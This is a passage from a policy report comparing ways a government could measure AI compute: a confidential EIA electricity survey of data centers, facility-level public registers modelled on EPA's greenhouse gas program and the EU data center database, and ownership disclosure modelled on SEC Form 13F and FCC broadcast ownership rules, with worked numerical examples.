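Other new rules would give officials data that identify the largest sites by name. 商傳媒 reported that federal regulators had approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads, which covers PJM, the grid serving much of the eastern United States. These rules strengthen the case for keeping EIA's survey confidential, because if grid supervisors can get the figures they need on individual sites elsewhere, EIA doesn't have to risk its respondents' trust by supplying them.

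### Replacing a model with a count

The government's current figures for data center electricity come from the shipments-based model that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory maintain for the Department of Energy. In simplified form, with an overhead factor for cooling and other supporting equipment:

energy = number of servers × average power of each × hours in the year × overhead factor

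Suppose there are 500,000 AI servers that use 5 kilowatts each on average, and that a data center uses 1.2 units of electricity for every unit its computers use. The model would give 500,000 × 5 kW × 8,760 hours × 1.2, or about 26 TWh a year. If the servers really average 4 kilowatts, because they spend more time idle than the researchers thought, the true total is 21 TWh. An error in any input causes a proportional error in the total. A survey that collects data centers' electricity bills avoids these errors.

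The laboratory's 2024 report estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, up from 60 TWh in 2016 (summarised in Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). It projected that use would double or triple by 2028 (Department of Energy, *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, 2024). The difference between doubling and tripling is as large as total use in 2023.

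Much of that range reflects uncertainty about the future, which a survey can't remove, but the model's estimates of past use are also uncertain. In 2016 the laboratory put data centers' use in 2014 at about 70 TWh, and its 2024 report put it closer to 60 TWh. The researchers had better data and methods by then, but users of the first figure had to wait eight years to learn that it was probably about a sixth too high.

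The survey's main benefit to the modelers would be a measured total each year, which would show them how far off their assumptions were. They would still need the model to cover server rooms below 1 megawatt, which the survey would leave out, and to forecast demand.

The Congressional Research Service mentions another option, which is to buy data from private firms that track the industry. This would be quicker because those firms already have the data. But they can't require anyone to answer, and a buyer can't easily check how they filled gaps in the data.

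### What the survey would reveal about AI

Form EIA-872 would be best at showing how much electricity data centers use and roughly where. If EIA keeps the pilots' questions, it would also show how much electricity they generate on site and how much they use for cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data center's total electricity use to the electricity its computing equipment uses. A site that uses 100 gigawatt-hours at a PUE of 1.25 has 80 gigawatt-hours left for its computers, and that figure is a better measure than the total of how much computing the site can do.

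EIA would have to ask about servers to learn about AI specifically. The senators' question about AI servers and general cloud computing would be the most valuable addition, because it would give the first measured national figure for AI's electricity use. EIA would need to define an AI server, and could start with "a server that contains accelerators."

Even then, electricity use would give only a rough estimate of compute. Suppose AI computing equipment drew an average of 10 gigawatts nationwide. If each accelerator, with its share of the server and network, used 1 to 2 kilowatts, the country would have 5 to 10 million accelerators. Their total speed would be even more uncertain, since newer chips do far more computation with the same power. Asking operators how many accelerators of each model they have would solve most of this, but it would lengthen the form, and operators consider that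 question much more sensitive.

The survey would also do little to show who controls the compute. A data center operator could accurately report a building's electricity use without mentioning that one AI developer rents every server in it. The survey would also not show whose models run there, or whether the servers are used to answer customers' questions or to train new models.

A confidential survey could measure concentration if it collected the necessary data. The Census Bureau already does this for most US industries. Every five years, it collects sales figures in confidence and publishes the combined share of the four largest companies in each industry, without giving their individual shares.

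Suppose four companies held 30, 25, 15 and 10 percent of the country's AI compute, and twenty others held 1 percent each. The agency could publish the four largest companies' combined share, 80 percent, and the antitrust index, which is the sum of the squared shares (900 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 20, or 1,870). The public would know how concentrated the industry was, and whether it was becoming more so, but not which company was the largest. The largest company could work out that the next three held 50 percent between them, which is one reason agencies have rules for withholding totals that reveal too much.

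For this, the agency would need to know who used each block of servers, as in Schedule B of the sample return. A question about tenants would stretch EIA's authority to collect energy information, though EIA could argue that it needs to know who is responsible for the demand. The Census Bureau might be better suited to run the survey, since it has long conducted business surveys, many of them mandatory.

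The Census Bureau has also shown that a statistical agency can measure deployment from the users' side. Since 2023 it has asked a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they use AI, and it publishes the results every two weeks. The survey can count a business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, which no survey of AI developers could do, but it doesn't show how heavily each business uses AI. A survey of data centers and a survey of users would each fill some of the other's gaps, but even together they wouldn't show which developers' models are being used.

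### Accountability and independence

The main weakness of this model is that it could not serve the senators' aim of holding particular companies to a pledge. Under CIPSEA, EIA could not tell them whether any of the seven had broken it. EIA could at most publish what data centers paid for electricity on average, which might be enough to show that the pledge was failing in general. But a company that had broken it could still truthfully say that the average proved nothing about its own conduct.

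The same would be true of more serious worries about AI. If one developer quietly gained the use of a third of the country's accelerators, the agency's staff could see it in the data but couldn't warn a regulator about that company, and the public would see only a rise in the index.

Confidentiality also makes the quality of the data depend heavily on the agency's staff. When EIA publishes a power plant's output, the plant's neighbours, competitors and customers can spot mistakes. Nobody outside the agency can check the figures in a confidential survey, so the staff have to notice when one looks wrong and call the company.

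In 2025 EIA lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, and it told staff that it would not publish that year's edition of its long-range international forecast. It is unclear how much the cuts have affected the data center survey. EIA launched the pilots and proposed the form within a year of Abbey's first remarks, which is quick for a new federal survey, but at the end of November, two months after the second round was due to finish, Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots. Adding 1,400 filers in an unfamiliar industry would be a lot of work for the reduced staff, particularly in the first year, when many filers will misread the questions.

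The law stops other officials from changing EIA's numbers, but it doesn't fully protect the agency from political pressure, because the president nominates its administrator and Congress sets its budget. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, another statistical agency, hours after it published weak employment figures. An administration that disliked a survey's findings about AI could replace the person in charge, or let the survey lapse for lack of staff.

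Outside researchers can provide some of the missing scrutiny. They can apply for confidential data through a website shared by the federal statistical agencies, and EIA requires successful applicants to meet its security conditions before they get access. An economist could check EIA's totals against the individual answers or study how concentrated the industry is, though the results still could not identify any company.

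## The case for public reports on each facility, on the model of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

Anyone can look up a large US power plant or factory on an EPA website and see how much greenhouse gas it released in a given year and who owns it. The figures come from the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which has covered individual sites since 2010. A similar register for AI would let a reader look up a data center by name, without the approved application and secure access that EIA requires of researchers.

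Many people affected by a data center have little use for a national total. A town council may want to know whether a nearby site uses more power and water than its developer predicted. A utility planning a new line may want to know how much power similar sites have drawn. A public register would serve both, and they could help keep it accurate by objecting to figures that looked wrong.

Published data are also hard to take back. EPA has proposed to end most of the program and has postponed filing deadlines, but the figures for 2010 to 2023 are already public.

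Outsiders have used those figures to measure how concentrated emissions are among companies, which only the agency could do if the survey were confidential. *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026), from EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, found that ten parent companies accounted for 23.3 percent of the direct emissions in the 2023 reports. Another ten accounted for 53.2 percent of the emissions from fuels and gases that suppliers sold. Outsiders can calculate these shares because each site must name its parent companies and report the percentage each owns.

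### How the program works

About 8,200 facilities, suppliers and carbon dioxide injection sites file reports each year, in 47 categories, according to EPA's description in the Federal Register (2026). The usual threshold is 25,000 metric tons a year, but some kinds of facility, such as cement plants and oil refineries, must file whatever their size. A site that falls below the threshold must keep filing until it has stayed under 25,000 tons for five consecutive years, or under 15,000 for three. This keeps the totals from jumping as sites near the threshold move above and below it.

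Reports for each calendar year are normally due the following March 31. EPA's software checks them, and the filer has to correct or explain any figure it flags, as with Call Reports. EPA doesn't require an outside auditor, although California does for its own similar program. The agency usually releases the data 10 or 11 months after the year ends, through an online map and search tool called FLIGHT.

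The Clean Air Act doesn't let a company keep its emissions data secret. For other items on the reporting form, EPA generally decides in advance whether to publish the answers from a whole category of filers. EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting* lists several such decisions, which the agency made in the same rules that changed the form. A cement plant therefore knows before it files which answers will be public, and EPA doesn't have to argue with each company about what to publish.

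Some sensitive figures never enter EPA's files. A chemical company may need a plant's production volume to calculate its emissions, and competitors would like to know that number. The company enters it into EPA's software, which checks it and calculates the emissions but doesn't keep the input. The company must keep its own record in case EPA asks for it. An AI register could work the same way. An operator would enter how many accelerators of each model it had, and the software would pass on only their combined speed.

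### Counting at both ends

Both emitters and fuel suppliers file reports. A refinery or gas distributor reports the carbon dioxide that its products will release when customers burn them, so EPA can count emissions from cars without collecting a report from every driver. This lets a program with so few filers cover what EDGI puts at 85 to 90 percent of US emissions.

A gas distributor and the power plant it supplies both report the plant's gas. Adding their figures together would count that gas twice, but readers can check one figure against the other.

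For AI, the suppliers would be chip sellers and the emitters would be data centers. Suppose sellers reported delivering 3 million accelerators to US buyers in a year, and data centers reported installing 2.5 million. The other 500,000 might be in warehouses, at sites below the reporting threshold, in another country, or in data centers that failed to file a required report. The agency would know how many chips to look for but not where they were, and warehouses would become an unlikely explanation if the gap kept growing.

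The check would be harder for chips than for fuel. A customer burns a gallon of gasoline once, but a chip works for years and its owner can resell it, so the agency would have to keep a running total of chips sold and subtract those scrapped or exported. Fuel also releases nearly the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever it burns, while a chip may be busy or idle. Sellers' reports could therefore confirm how much computing capacity exists but not how much of it companies use.

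Sellers would also have a stronger claim to secrecy than data centers. A supplier's "emissions" are its sales expressed in another unit, and EPA withholds some suppliers' figures for that reason. A published list of every chip delivery would similarly reveal the seller's orders to competitors.

### One formula for everyone

EPA's rules tell each category of filer how to calculate its emissions. For a small gas boiler, the formula is

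carbon dioxide = gas burned × 53.06 kilograms per million BTU

where a BTU is a unit of heat. Larger units generally have to measure the heat or carbon content of their fuel instead of using a standard value, and many coal plants measure the gas in their chimneys. Two boilers that burn the same amount of the same gas will therefore report the same emissions, whoever owns them.

The formula works well for burning fuel, because nearly all the carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide. It has worked much less well for methane, the main component of natural gas, which escapes from oil and gas sites through leaks and faulty equipment. For much of this equipment, companies traditionally estimated emissions by multiplying the number of pieces by a standard leak rate. Some of these rates came from field studies in the 1990s.

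Suppose a company has 1,000 well sites and the rule tells it to estimate emissions at a standard rate of 1 kilogram of methane an hour for each site. The company reports 1,000 kilograms an hour. The standard rate is correct for 995 of the sites, but at the other five a valve has stuck open and each site is leaking 400 kilograms an hour. The true total is 2,995 kilograms an hour, about three times the reported figure, even though the company followed the rule and its figure would pass an automatic check.

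Independent measurements suggest that something like this has happened across the industry. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Ramón Alvarez and colleagues (2018) used measurements from the ground and the air to estimate that the industry released 13 million metric tons of methane in 2015, about 60 percent more than EPA's national inventory showed. They thought the inventory probably missed emissions from malfunctioning equipment.

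In *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, Evan Sherwin and colleagues (2024) found that an average of 2.95 percent of the gas produced in the six regions they studied was escaping, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory. Regional rates ranged from 0.75 to 9.63 percent. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2 percent of well sites produced most of the well-site emissions.

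Both studies compared their measurements with EPA's national inventory, which relies heavily on data from the reporting program but adds estimates for sites that don't file. A more direct test comes from landfills, which also calculate their methane by a prescribed formula. In *Quantifying methane emissions from United States landfills* (2024), Daniel Cusworth and colleagues flew over more than 200 landfills and found that emissions averaged about 1.4 times what the landfills had reported to the program.

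EPA revised the oil and gas method in May 2024, with most of the changes applying to emissions from 2025 onward. Companies must now report large individual releases, such as those from the stuck valves in the example. *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026) reports that one industry consultant predicted reported methane would rise about 16 percent, while another predicted that some companies' figures would rise four- to tenfold. The gas producer EQT has named the new rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025.

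If the true figure is three times the old one, a 16 percent rise would leave most of the gap open. Any rise caused by the new method also makes trends harder to read, since a company could cut its leaks in 2025 and still report more methane than in 2024.

A formula for AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rule written in 2025 converts power into computing capacity at one unit per megawatt, and two years later the newest chips deliver 2.5 units. One company has 100 megawatts of old chips and another has 100 megawatts of new ones. Both would follow the rule and report 100 units, but the second would have 250, or 71 percent of the two companies' total. The formula would understate capacity most at the companies with the best hardware, which are the ones a government most wants to know about.

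A register could avoid this by collecting the number of chips of each model and leaving the conversion until later. If the agency or an outside researcher then found a better formula, they could apply it to old reports as well as new ones. The agency would have to keep the chip counts, so it would have to give up the software that doesn't retain its inputs.

### Europe's register of data centers

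The European Union already collects data on individual data centers. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive told member states to make operators publish information about their energy use, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) specified what operators had to send to a new European database. It covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, half the threshold EIA has proposed. The first reports were due in September 2024, and since then the deadline has been May 15 each year. Operators file separately for each location. Their reports cover:

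- the owner, operator, location and type of data center;
- installed computing power, total energy use and the energy used by the computing equipment;
- water use, cooling temperatures and reuse of waste heat;
- renewable energy, divided into certificates, purchase contracts and on-site generation;
- the capacity of servers and storage, and the volume of data traffic.

The regulation prescribes measurement methods for most of these items, including where in the building an operator should meter electricity. But none of the items is a count of accelerators, and the measure of server capacity is a poor guide to AI computing because it comes from a benchmark built around ordinary processors. An operator that rents out space may also collect its tenants' figures anonymously, in which case even the operator wouldn't know which tenant supplied which figures.

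Compliance was poor in the first round. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counted reports from 770 data centers, 35 percent of an estimated 2,199. Germany supplied 335 of them, or 73 percent of its estimated total. Ireland, where data centers use more than a fifth of all electricity, supplied 18 out of an estimated 123. There were no usable figures from six countries. The true compliance rate is uncertain, because only 608 of the 770 were above the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold and nobody knows how many of the 2,199 were.

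The reports that did arrive also had problems. Sites reported an average of 17 megawatts of installed computing equipment, which used an average of 15.5 gigawatt-hours in the year. Running 17 megawatts of equipment at full power all year would use about 150 gigawatt-hours, so the averages imply that the equipment ran at about 10 percent of full power. The medians, 1.3 megawatts and 5.4 gigawatt-hours, imply nearly 50 percent. Some sites may have answered only one of the questions, but more likely a few operators entered figures in the wrong units. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reported that the Commission considered only 80 percent of the data accurate and reliable.

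Large Dutch facilities seem to have omitted energy figures more often than small ones. In filings that the Uptime Institute (2025) examined, 27 percent of facilities gave no figures for total energy and computing energy, but those facilities had 48 percent of the reported floor space. A total based on the remaining facilities would miss much of the industry's energy use.

The public can see only totals and averages, which the European Commission publishes on an online dashboard for each country and for the EU as a whole. The dashboard breaks the averages down by type and size only where a category has at least three data centers. The regulation treats all information about individual data centers as confidential. National governments can see the reports from their own territory, and the Commission can see all of them.

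The first draft of the regulation said only that the Commission would publish the data in aggregate. Schmidt and Joyner found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope then proposed identical wording to make each site's data confidential, and that the final text followed it almost word for word. The Commission said confidentiality had always been part of its plan. Ten legal scholars thought the clause might break EU transparency rules, and members of the European Parliament have since asked the Commission to drop it, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

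People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that officials feared operators would stop reporting if the Commission published each site's figures. They may be right, but most operators don't appear to have reported even with their figures kept secret. EPA publishes emissions by name and still gets about 8,200 reports a year, helped by fines that can exceed $100,000 a day. The EU leaves penalties to its member states, and weak enforcement probably explains more of the missing reports than the publication rule does.

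The EU is moving toward publishing limited information about each data center. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the Commission proposed a scheme to rate individual sites on September 21, 2026, and that the European Parliament and Council had two months to examine it. A database would issue a public label for each site, with the first due by August 15, 2027. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a July draft in which the label grades energy and water efficiency from A to G. The label also covers where the energy comes from, whether the site can adjust its demand to help the grid, and whether it is ready to supply waste heat to others. Sites that support defence or civil protection are exempt.

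The label would reveal little of the information otherwise kept secret. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) exempts from confidentiality only what appears on the label, and only in the form shown there. A reader could learn that a site was efficient without learning how much electricity it used. The draft would also add automatic warnings when operators enter figures that look wrong, and have the Commission consider auditing in a later review.

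### One AI site under both schemes

Suppose an AI data center's computers draw 100 megawatts on average over a year. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 120 megawatts. On-site gas turbines supply half of that, and the grid supplies the rest.

EPA's program would require a report on the turbines. They generate 60 MW × 8,760 hours, or 525,600 megawatt-hours. If they need 10 million BTU of gas for each megawatt-hour, then

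525,600 × 10 × 53.06 kg = about 279,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide

This is 11 times the threshold. Turbines averaging as little as 5.4 megawatts would be enough to bring a site into the program.

The EU scheme would instead collect the site's total electricity use, 1,051 gigawatt-hours, and the computers' share, 876 gigawatt-hours. Dividing the first by the second gives a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) puts a PUE above 1.15 and up to 1.25 in class B.

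| Fact about the site | EPA program | EU scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and location | public | filed, but confidential |
| Carbon dioxide from the turbines | public | not collected |
| Total electricity use | not collected | public only as part of national and EU totals |
| Electricity used by the computers | not collected | filed, but confidential |
| Efficiency | not collected | public only in averages; class B on the planned label |
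| Number of accelerators | not collected | not collected |
| Who rents the computers | not collected | not collected |

If the operator replaced the turbines with grid power, the emissions would move to the reports of power plants elsewhere. The data center would then drop out of EPA's register, because the program doesn't count purchased electricity and exempts emergency generators. Its computers would do the same work, and its total in the EU database wouldn't change. Anyone who used EPA's figures to track AI would rank a small site with its own turbines above a much larger one on the grid.

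An AI register could combine EPA's publication rule with the EU's energy questions and add a count of accelerators by model. Readers could then compare the computing capacity of any two sites. To add up the capacity one AI developer controlled, they would also need the register to list each site's tenants.

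## The case for disclosing who holds and controls compute, on the model of Form 13F and broadcast ownership reports

A register of each data center's tenants would show who was using the chips, but not who owned or lent to those tenants. Suppose three AI developers each rent a tenth of the country's accelerators, and one investor can appoint most of the directors of all three. The register would show three companies with 10 percent each, even though one investor could direct the use of 30 percent.

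Compute gives power to whoever can decide what runs on it and whoever can take it away. A government worried about concentration of power needs to know who those people are, which it can't learn from the number of chips in each building. Outsiders can already roughly estimate the amount of compute from chip sales, electricity use and satellite photographs. But they can't see leases, loan agreements or shareholders' agreements, so a legal duty to report would add the most information if it covered these.

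Companies already use some of the largest sites without fully owning them. In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80 percent of the joint venture developing its Hyperion data center campus in Louisiana. Meta would own 20 percent and lease the whole campus. A list of owners would show Meta with a fifth of the site, though Meta would use all of it.

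Two US regimes deal with similar problems. Form 13F covers people who manage other people's shares, and the FCC's ownership reports cover people who may influence a broadcast station without holding its license. The case for applying either to AI is extrapolated from how it works for stocks or stations.

### How Form 13F assigns shares to managers

Congress set out in the *Securities Acts Amendments of 1975* to have the SEC collect and publish the holdings of institutional investment managers, such as banks, insurers and investment advisers. It expected this to increase investors' confidence in the markets, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026). The SEC adopted Form 13F as an annual report in *Filing and Reporting Requirements Relating to Institutional Investment Managers* (1978) and made it quarterly the following year.

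The attribution rule depends on who has "investment discretion", the power to decide which securities an account buys or sells. A manager who makes those decisions in practice has it even if someone else is formally responsible. If a pension fund hires an outside firm to pick its stocks, the firm reports them, even though the money belongs to the pensioners. A parent company also has discretion over anything managed by a company it controls. People who invest only their own money don't file.

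A manager with discretion over at least $100 million of listed securities at the end of any month must file Form 13F for the quarter ending that December and for the next three quarters, even if the portfolio then shrinks. Whether $100 million is still the right threshold is in dispute. Each report is due within 45 days of the end of the quarter. The manager reports the number of shares and market value of each holding on the SEC's list of covered securities, but may omit positions of fewer than 10,000 shares that are also worth less than $200,000. The reports are public, though a manager can ask the SEC to temporarily withhold a position from publication.

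For each position, the manager also states whether it has sole or shared investment discretion and how many of the shares it can vote. These go in separate columns because a manager can choose the shares while its client keeps the vote.

Shared discretion creates a risk of double counting. Suppose a bank's parent company and trust department both have discretion over the same $500 million of shares. If both listed them, a reader would count $1 billion. The SEC therefore lets the parent list the shares for both, while the trust department files a one-page notice that names the parent. If the trust department also had $200 million of shares that the parent didn't report, it would list only those and refer readers to the parent for the rest.

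The SEC tells managers filing Form 13F to leave out short positions, which are bets that a share will fall, and not to subtract them from the holdings they report. A manager who owns a million shares of a company and has sold a million short therefore reports a million, despite having no net stake. Managers also omit options they have sold, most debt, shares in mutual funds, and shares that trade only abroad. They omit private companies too, so the form could not have shown who owned OpenAI or Anthropic while their shares were private.

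Archegos, which managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang, used swaps to build enormous hidden positions in ViacomCBS and a few other companies. Banks bought the shares and passed the gains and losses on to Archegos, so the banks appeared as the holders. When the prices fell in March 2021, Archegos collapsed and the banks lost more than $10 billion. If only the owners of chips had to report them, an AI developer that reserved chips by contract could stay hidden in the same way.

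### What researchers learned from the holdings

Economists have used Form 13F filings to study common ownership, in which the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies. A company run for such investors might compete less hard, because when it takes business from a rival, the investors lose on their stake in the rival what they gain on their stake in the company.

One way to measure this is the weight that a company would put on a dollar of its rival's profit, compared with a dollar of its own, if its shareholders influenced it in proportion to their shares:

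weight = sum of (each investor's share of the company × the same investor's share of the rival) ÷ sum of (each investor's share of the company)²

Suppose a fund holds 10 percent of two airlines, a founder holds 20 percent of the first and none of the second, and everyone else's stakes are tiny. The weight the first airline's managers place on the second's profits, relative to their own airline's, is (0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10² + 0.20²), or 0.2. If the founder sold out to thousands of small investors, that weight would rise to 1, and the managers would value both airlines' profits equally, even though the fund hadn't bought any more shares.

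Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson calculated these weights for the companies in the S&P 500 index in *Common Ownership in America: 1980–2017* (2021). The average rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017. They attributed most of the rise to index funds and to investors diversifying more.

Economists dispute whether common ownership has made companies compete less. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that it had raised US airfares by 3 to 7 percent. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalysed the evidence and concluded that the correlation with prices came from the airlines' market shares, which were part of the measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines.

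It matters for AI that outsiders were able to debate common ownership. Congress didn't have the issue in mind in 1975, but economists could study it decades later, and check one another's results, because the SEC had published every position. They couldn't have done this if the agency had released only a concentration index.

Form 13F data have never been very clean, though. Acceptance by the SEC's filing system confirms only that a report arrived, and the SEC tells managers to check their own figures afterwards. A bank's Call Report, by contrast, must pass arithmetic checks before it is accepted. In 2010 the SEC's inspector general found that no office in the agency regularly reviewed the 13F data, although Congress had expected the SEC to use them extensively, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Backus and colleagues collected the original filings themselves because the commercial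 database that many researchers relied on had gaps.

The SEC has not always noticed when managers failed to file. In September 2024 it announced penalties against managers who had not filed Form 13F, and some other managers learned only from those cases that they had to file, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *FAQs SEC Form 13F enforcement actions* (2024). Managers rounded values to the nearest thousand dollars until 2023 and now round to the nearest dollar, so anyone who overlooks the change can be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

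### How the FCC traces a station to its owners

According to the Government Accountability Office, the FCC began collecting ownership reports in the 1940s to help it limit how many stations one owner could hold. The FCC still has such limits, so it needs to decide who counts as an owner.

Commercial stations file Form 323 and noncommercial stations file Form 323-E. Both are due by December 1 of odd-numbered years and describe ownership as of October 1, according to CustomsMobile's *Ownership reports*, an unofficial copy of the regulations. Owners must also file within 30 days of completing a sale or transfer. The FCC waived the 2025 round but kept the duty to report after a transfer, according to its notice *Media Bureau Waives Requirement for Broadcasters to File Biennial Ownership Reports* (2025).

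The company that holds a station's license must supply a chart of the companies above it. Each company in the chain with an interest that counts under FCC rules files its own report, according to the FCC's *Form 323 Frequently Asked Questions*. A reader can follow the reports from the station up to the people at the top. The reports also list directors and officers, whether or not they own shares.

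An interest counts, or is "attributable", if it gives the holder a realistic chance of influencing the station's programming or other core operations. The FCC has turned this idea into several tests:

- A voting stake counts from 5 percent.
- For investment companies, insurers and bank trust departments, which the FCC presumes to be passive, the level is 20 percent.
- An investor's debt and equity count if together they exceed 33 percent of the station's total asset value, and the investor also either supplies more than 15 percent of its weekly programming hours or has an attributable interest in other media in the same market.

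The third test, which the FCC calls "equity/debt plus", dates from 1999. Before then, loans and nonvoting shares generally didn't count, even when they exceeded 50 percent. A company could have financed most of a station and supplied its programs without appearing as an owner. An AI disclosure test based only on votes would have the same gap. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights, and Google also supplied Anthropic with computing power. Such a test would not count Google's stake, however large it became.

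To calculate an indirect stake, the FCC multiplies the percentages along the ownership chain, but it treats any link above 50 percent as full control and leaves it out. Suppose a fund owns 10 percent of a holding company, which owns 30 percent of a station. The fund's stake is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percent, and doesn't count. If the holding company owned 51 percent of the station, the fund's stake would be 10 percent and would count.

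The FCC doesn't attribute a station to its minority shareholders if a single shareholder has more than half of the votes, because the others can't outvote that shareholder. Under this exemption, a 49 percent holder can go unreported even if the majority holder consults it about everything.

### Gaps in the broadcast data

Since 1999 the FCC has also used Form 323 to record owners' sex, race and ethnicity, because it wants more women and minorities to own stations. GAO found in its 2008 report *Media Ownership* that these data could not support reliable totals. Partnerships, sole owners and noncommercial stations didn't have to report this information. Some owners put their answers in attachments, which the FCC's database couldn't search. The database also kept incorrect forms alongside their corrected versions, so a simple count could include both.

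The FCC didn't verify the demographic answers either. The one staff member who reviewed the television reports concentrated on enforcement, checking whether owners were complying with the limits on owning several stations and with the citizenship rules.

The FCC improved its broadcast ownership reports in several ways in 2009. It set a single reference date, because nobody could identify reliable trends when stations filed on different dates. It also required a number for each owner, so that users could tell whether the J. Smith on two reports was the same person.

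The FCC took seven years to settle how to identify broadcast owners. Owners had to provide a Social Security number to get an ordinary FCC registration number, and many objected. The agency therefore let filers generate a special number for owners who refused to provide one. The FCC's *Promoting Diversification of Ownership in the Broadcasting Services* (2016) concluded that these special numbers didn't reliably identify owners, and largely replaced them. An owner can now get a number by giving a full name, home address, date of birth and the last four digits of the Social Security number.

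Companies were also hard to track because different parts of one corporate group could obtain different identification numbers. An AI register would have the same problem from the start, since developers often set up a separate company for each data center project.

Even with the improved reports, FCC staff had to ask many stations for corrections and classify others by hand. They left out reports from which they could not calculate who held the votes. They found that members of racial minorities held majority voting interests in 30 of 1,348 full-power commercial television stations in 2011, and in 41 of 1,386 in 2013. With so few minority-owned stations, a handful of mistakes could account for much of the apparent increase.

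Courts disagreed about how much the gaps mattered. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia told the FCC that if it needed better data to justify its ownership rules, "it must get the data". The FCC relaxed several of those rules in 2017, and the same court overturned that decision in 2019. According to Oyez's *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*, the court objected that the FCC had tried to draw a trend from two incompatible datasets, one from the Commerce Department and one from Form 323.

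The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). According to Courthouse News, Justice Brett Kavanaugh acknowledged that the FCC's data were far from perfect but wrote that this was common in government and that no law required the agency to commission its own studies. The FCC had admitted the gaps and asked the public for better evidence but received none, according to *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Decision to Abolish Media Ownership Rules*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. An agency can therefore run an ownership survey for two decades, base policy on flawed results and still win in court. If Congress wanted reliable data on who controls compute, it would have to write the standard into the law.

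Contracts cause a different kind of gap. In the television market around Scranton, Pennsylvania, GAO counted eight stations with seven owners, but agreements to share programming or advertising sales joined the stations into three loose commercial groups. The attribution rules cover only some of these agreements.

Ownership reports are also open to evasion. When Sinclair tried to buy Tribune Media in 2018, it planned to sell the Chicago station WGN-TV to a business associate of its chairman, at a price the FCC thought suspiciously low. Sinclair would have provided many of the station's services and had an option to buy it back. The FCC questioned whether this was a real sale and sent the merger to a hearing, and the deal collapsed. The FCC could question the sale because it had the contracts, while an ownership report would have shown only the associate's name.

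### One block of chips under three rules

Suppose there are 100,000 accelerators with the following parties behind them:

- A, a bank, lent 70 percent of the purchase price.
- B, a company set up for the project, owns the chips.
- C, a cloud company, leases them from B and runs them.
- D, an AI developer, has reserved all of them from C for five years.
- E, a large technology company, holds 30 percent of D's voting shares.

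Who would have to report them depends on the attribution rule.

| Party | Legal title | Discretion over use (Form 13F) | Attributable interest (FCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no, unless it also supplies the chips or has an interest in other compute |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | only if it can rent out chips that D leaves idle | yes |
| D | no | yes | yes |
| E | no | only if it controls D | yes, unless another shareholder has a majority |

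Attributing compute to whoever holds legal title is the easiest rule to apply but the least informative, because the legal owner may have no employees and no say in how the chips are used.

If whoever has discretion over the chips' use must report them, D reports, because it chooses what to run. If C could rent out the chips whenever D left them idle, C and D would share discretion, and one of them would list the chips for both. An AI rule would have to depart from Form 13F's treatment of lending, under which someone who lends out shares continues to report them and the borrower doesn't. Applied to leased chips, that treatment would make B report instead of D.

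The third column adapts the FCC's tests, treating C's lease and D's reservation like an agreement to program most of another station's airtime. The FCC attributes that station to the programmer if the programmer also has a station in the same market. A is well over the 33 percent level for debt and equity, but attribution would also require a second connection. A would have one if it were a chip maker financing its own customer, but not if it were a bank.

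Bloomberg reported on one such deal in October 2025, in which Elon Musk's xAI was arranging $20 billion through a separate company that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years. Nvidia was to invest up to $2 billion, or 10 percent of the financing. As the supplier, it would have the second connection, but its share would be far below the 33 percent threshold. A regulator concerned about chip makers' influence would need a much lower threshold for them.

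To see how the choice of rule affects measured concentration, suppose the country has a million accelerators. Apart from the block of 100,000, all are used by the companies that own them: C and D have 100,000 each, E has 200,000, and ten unconnected companies have 50,000 each. The index is again the sum of the squared percentage shares.

| How the regulator assigns the chips | C | D | E | Index |
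|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the owner (B has 10%) | 10% | 10% | 20% | 950 |
| To the user, with D and E separate | 10% | 20% | 20% | 1,150 |
| To the user, with 30% of D's chips assigned to E | 10% | 14% | 26% | 1,222 |
| To the user, with all of D's chips assigned to E | 10% | – | 40% | 1,950 |

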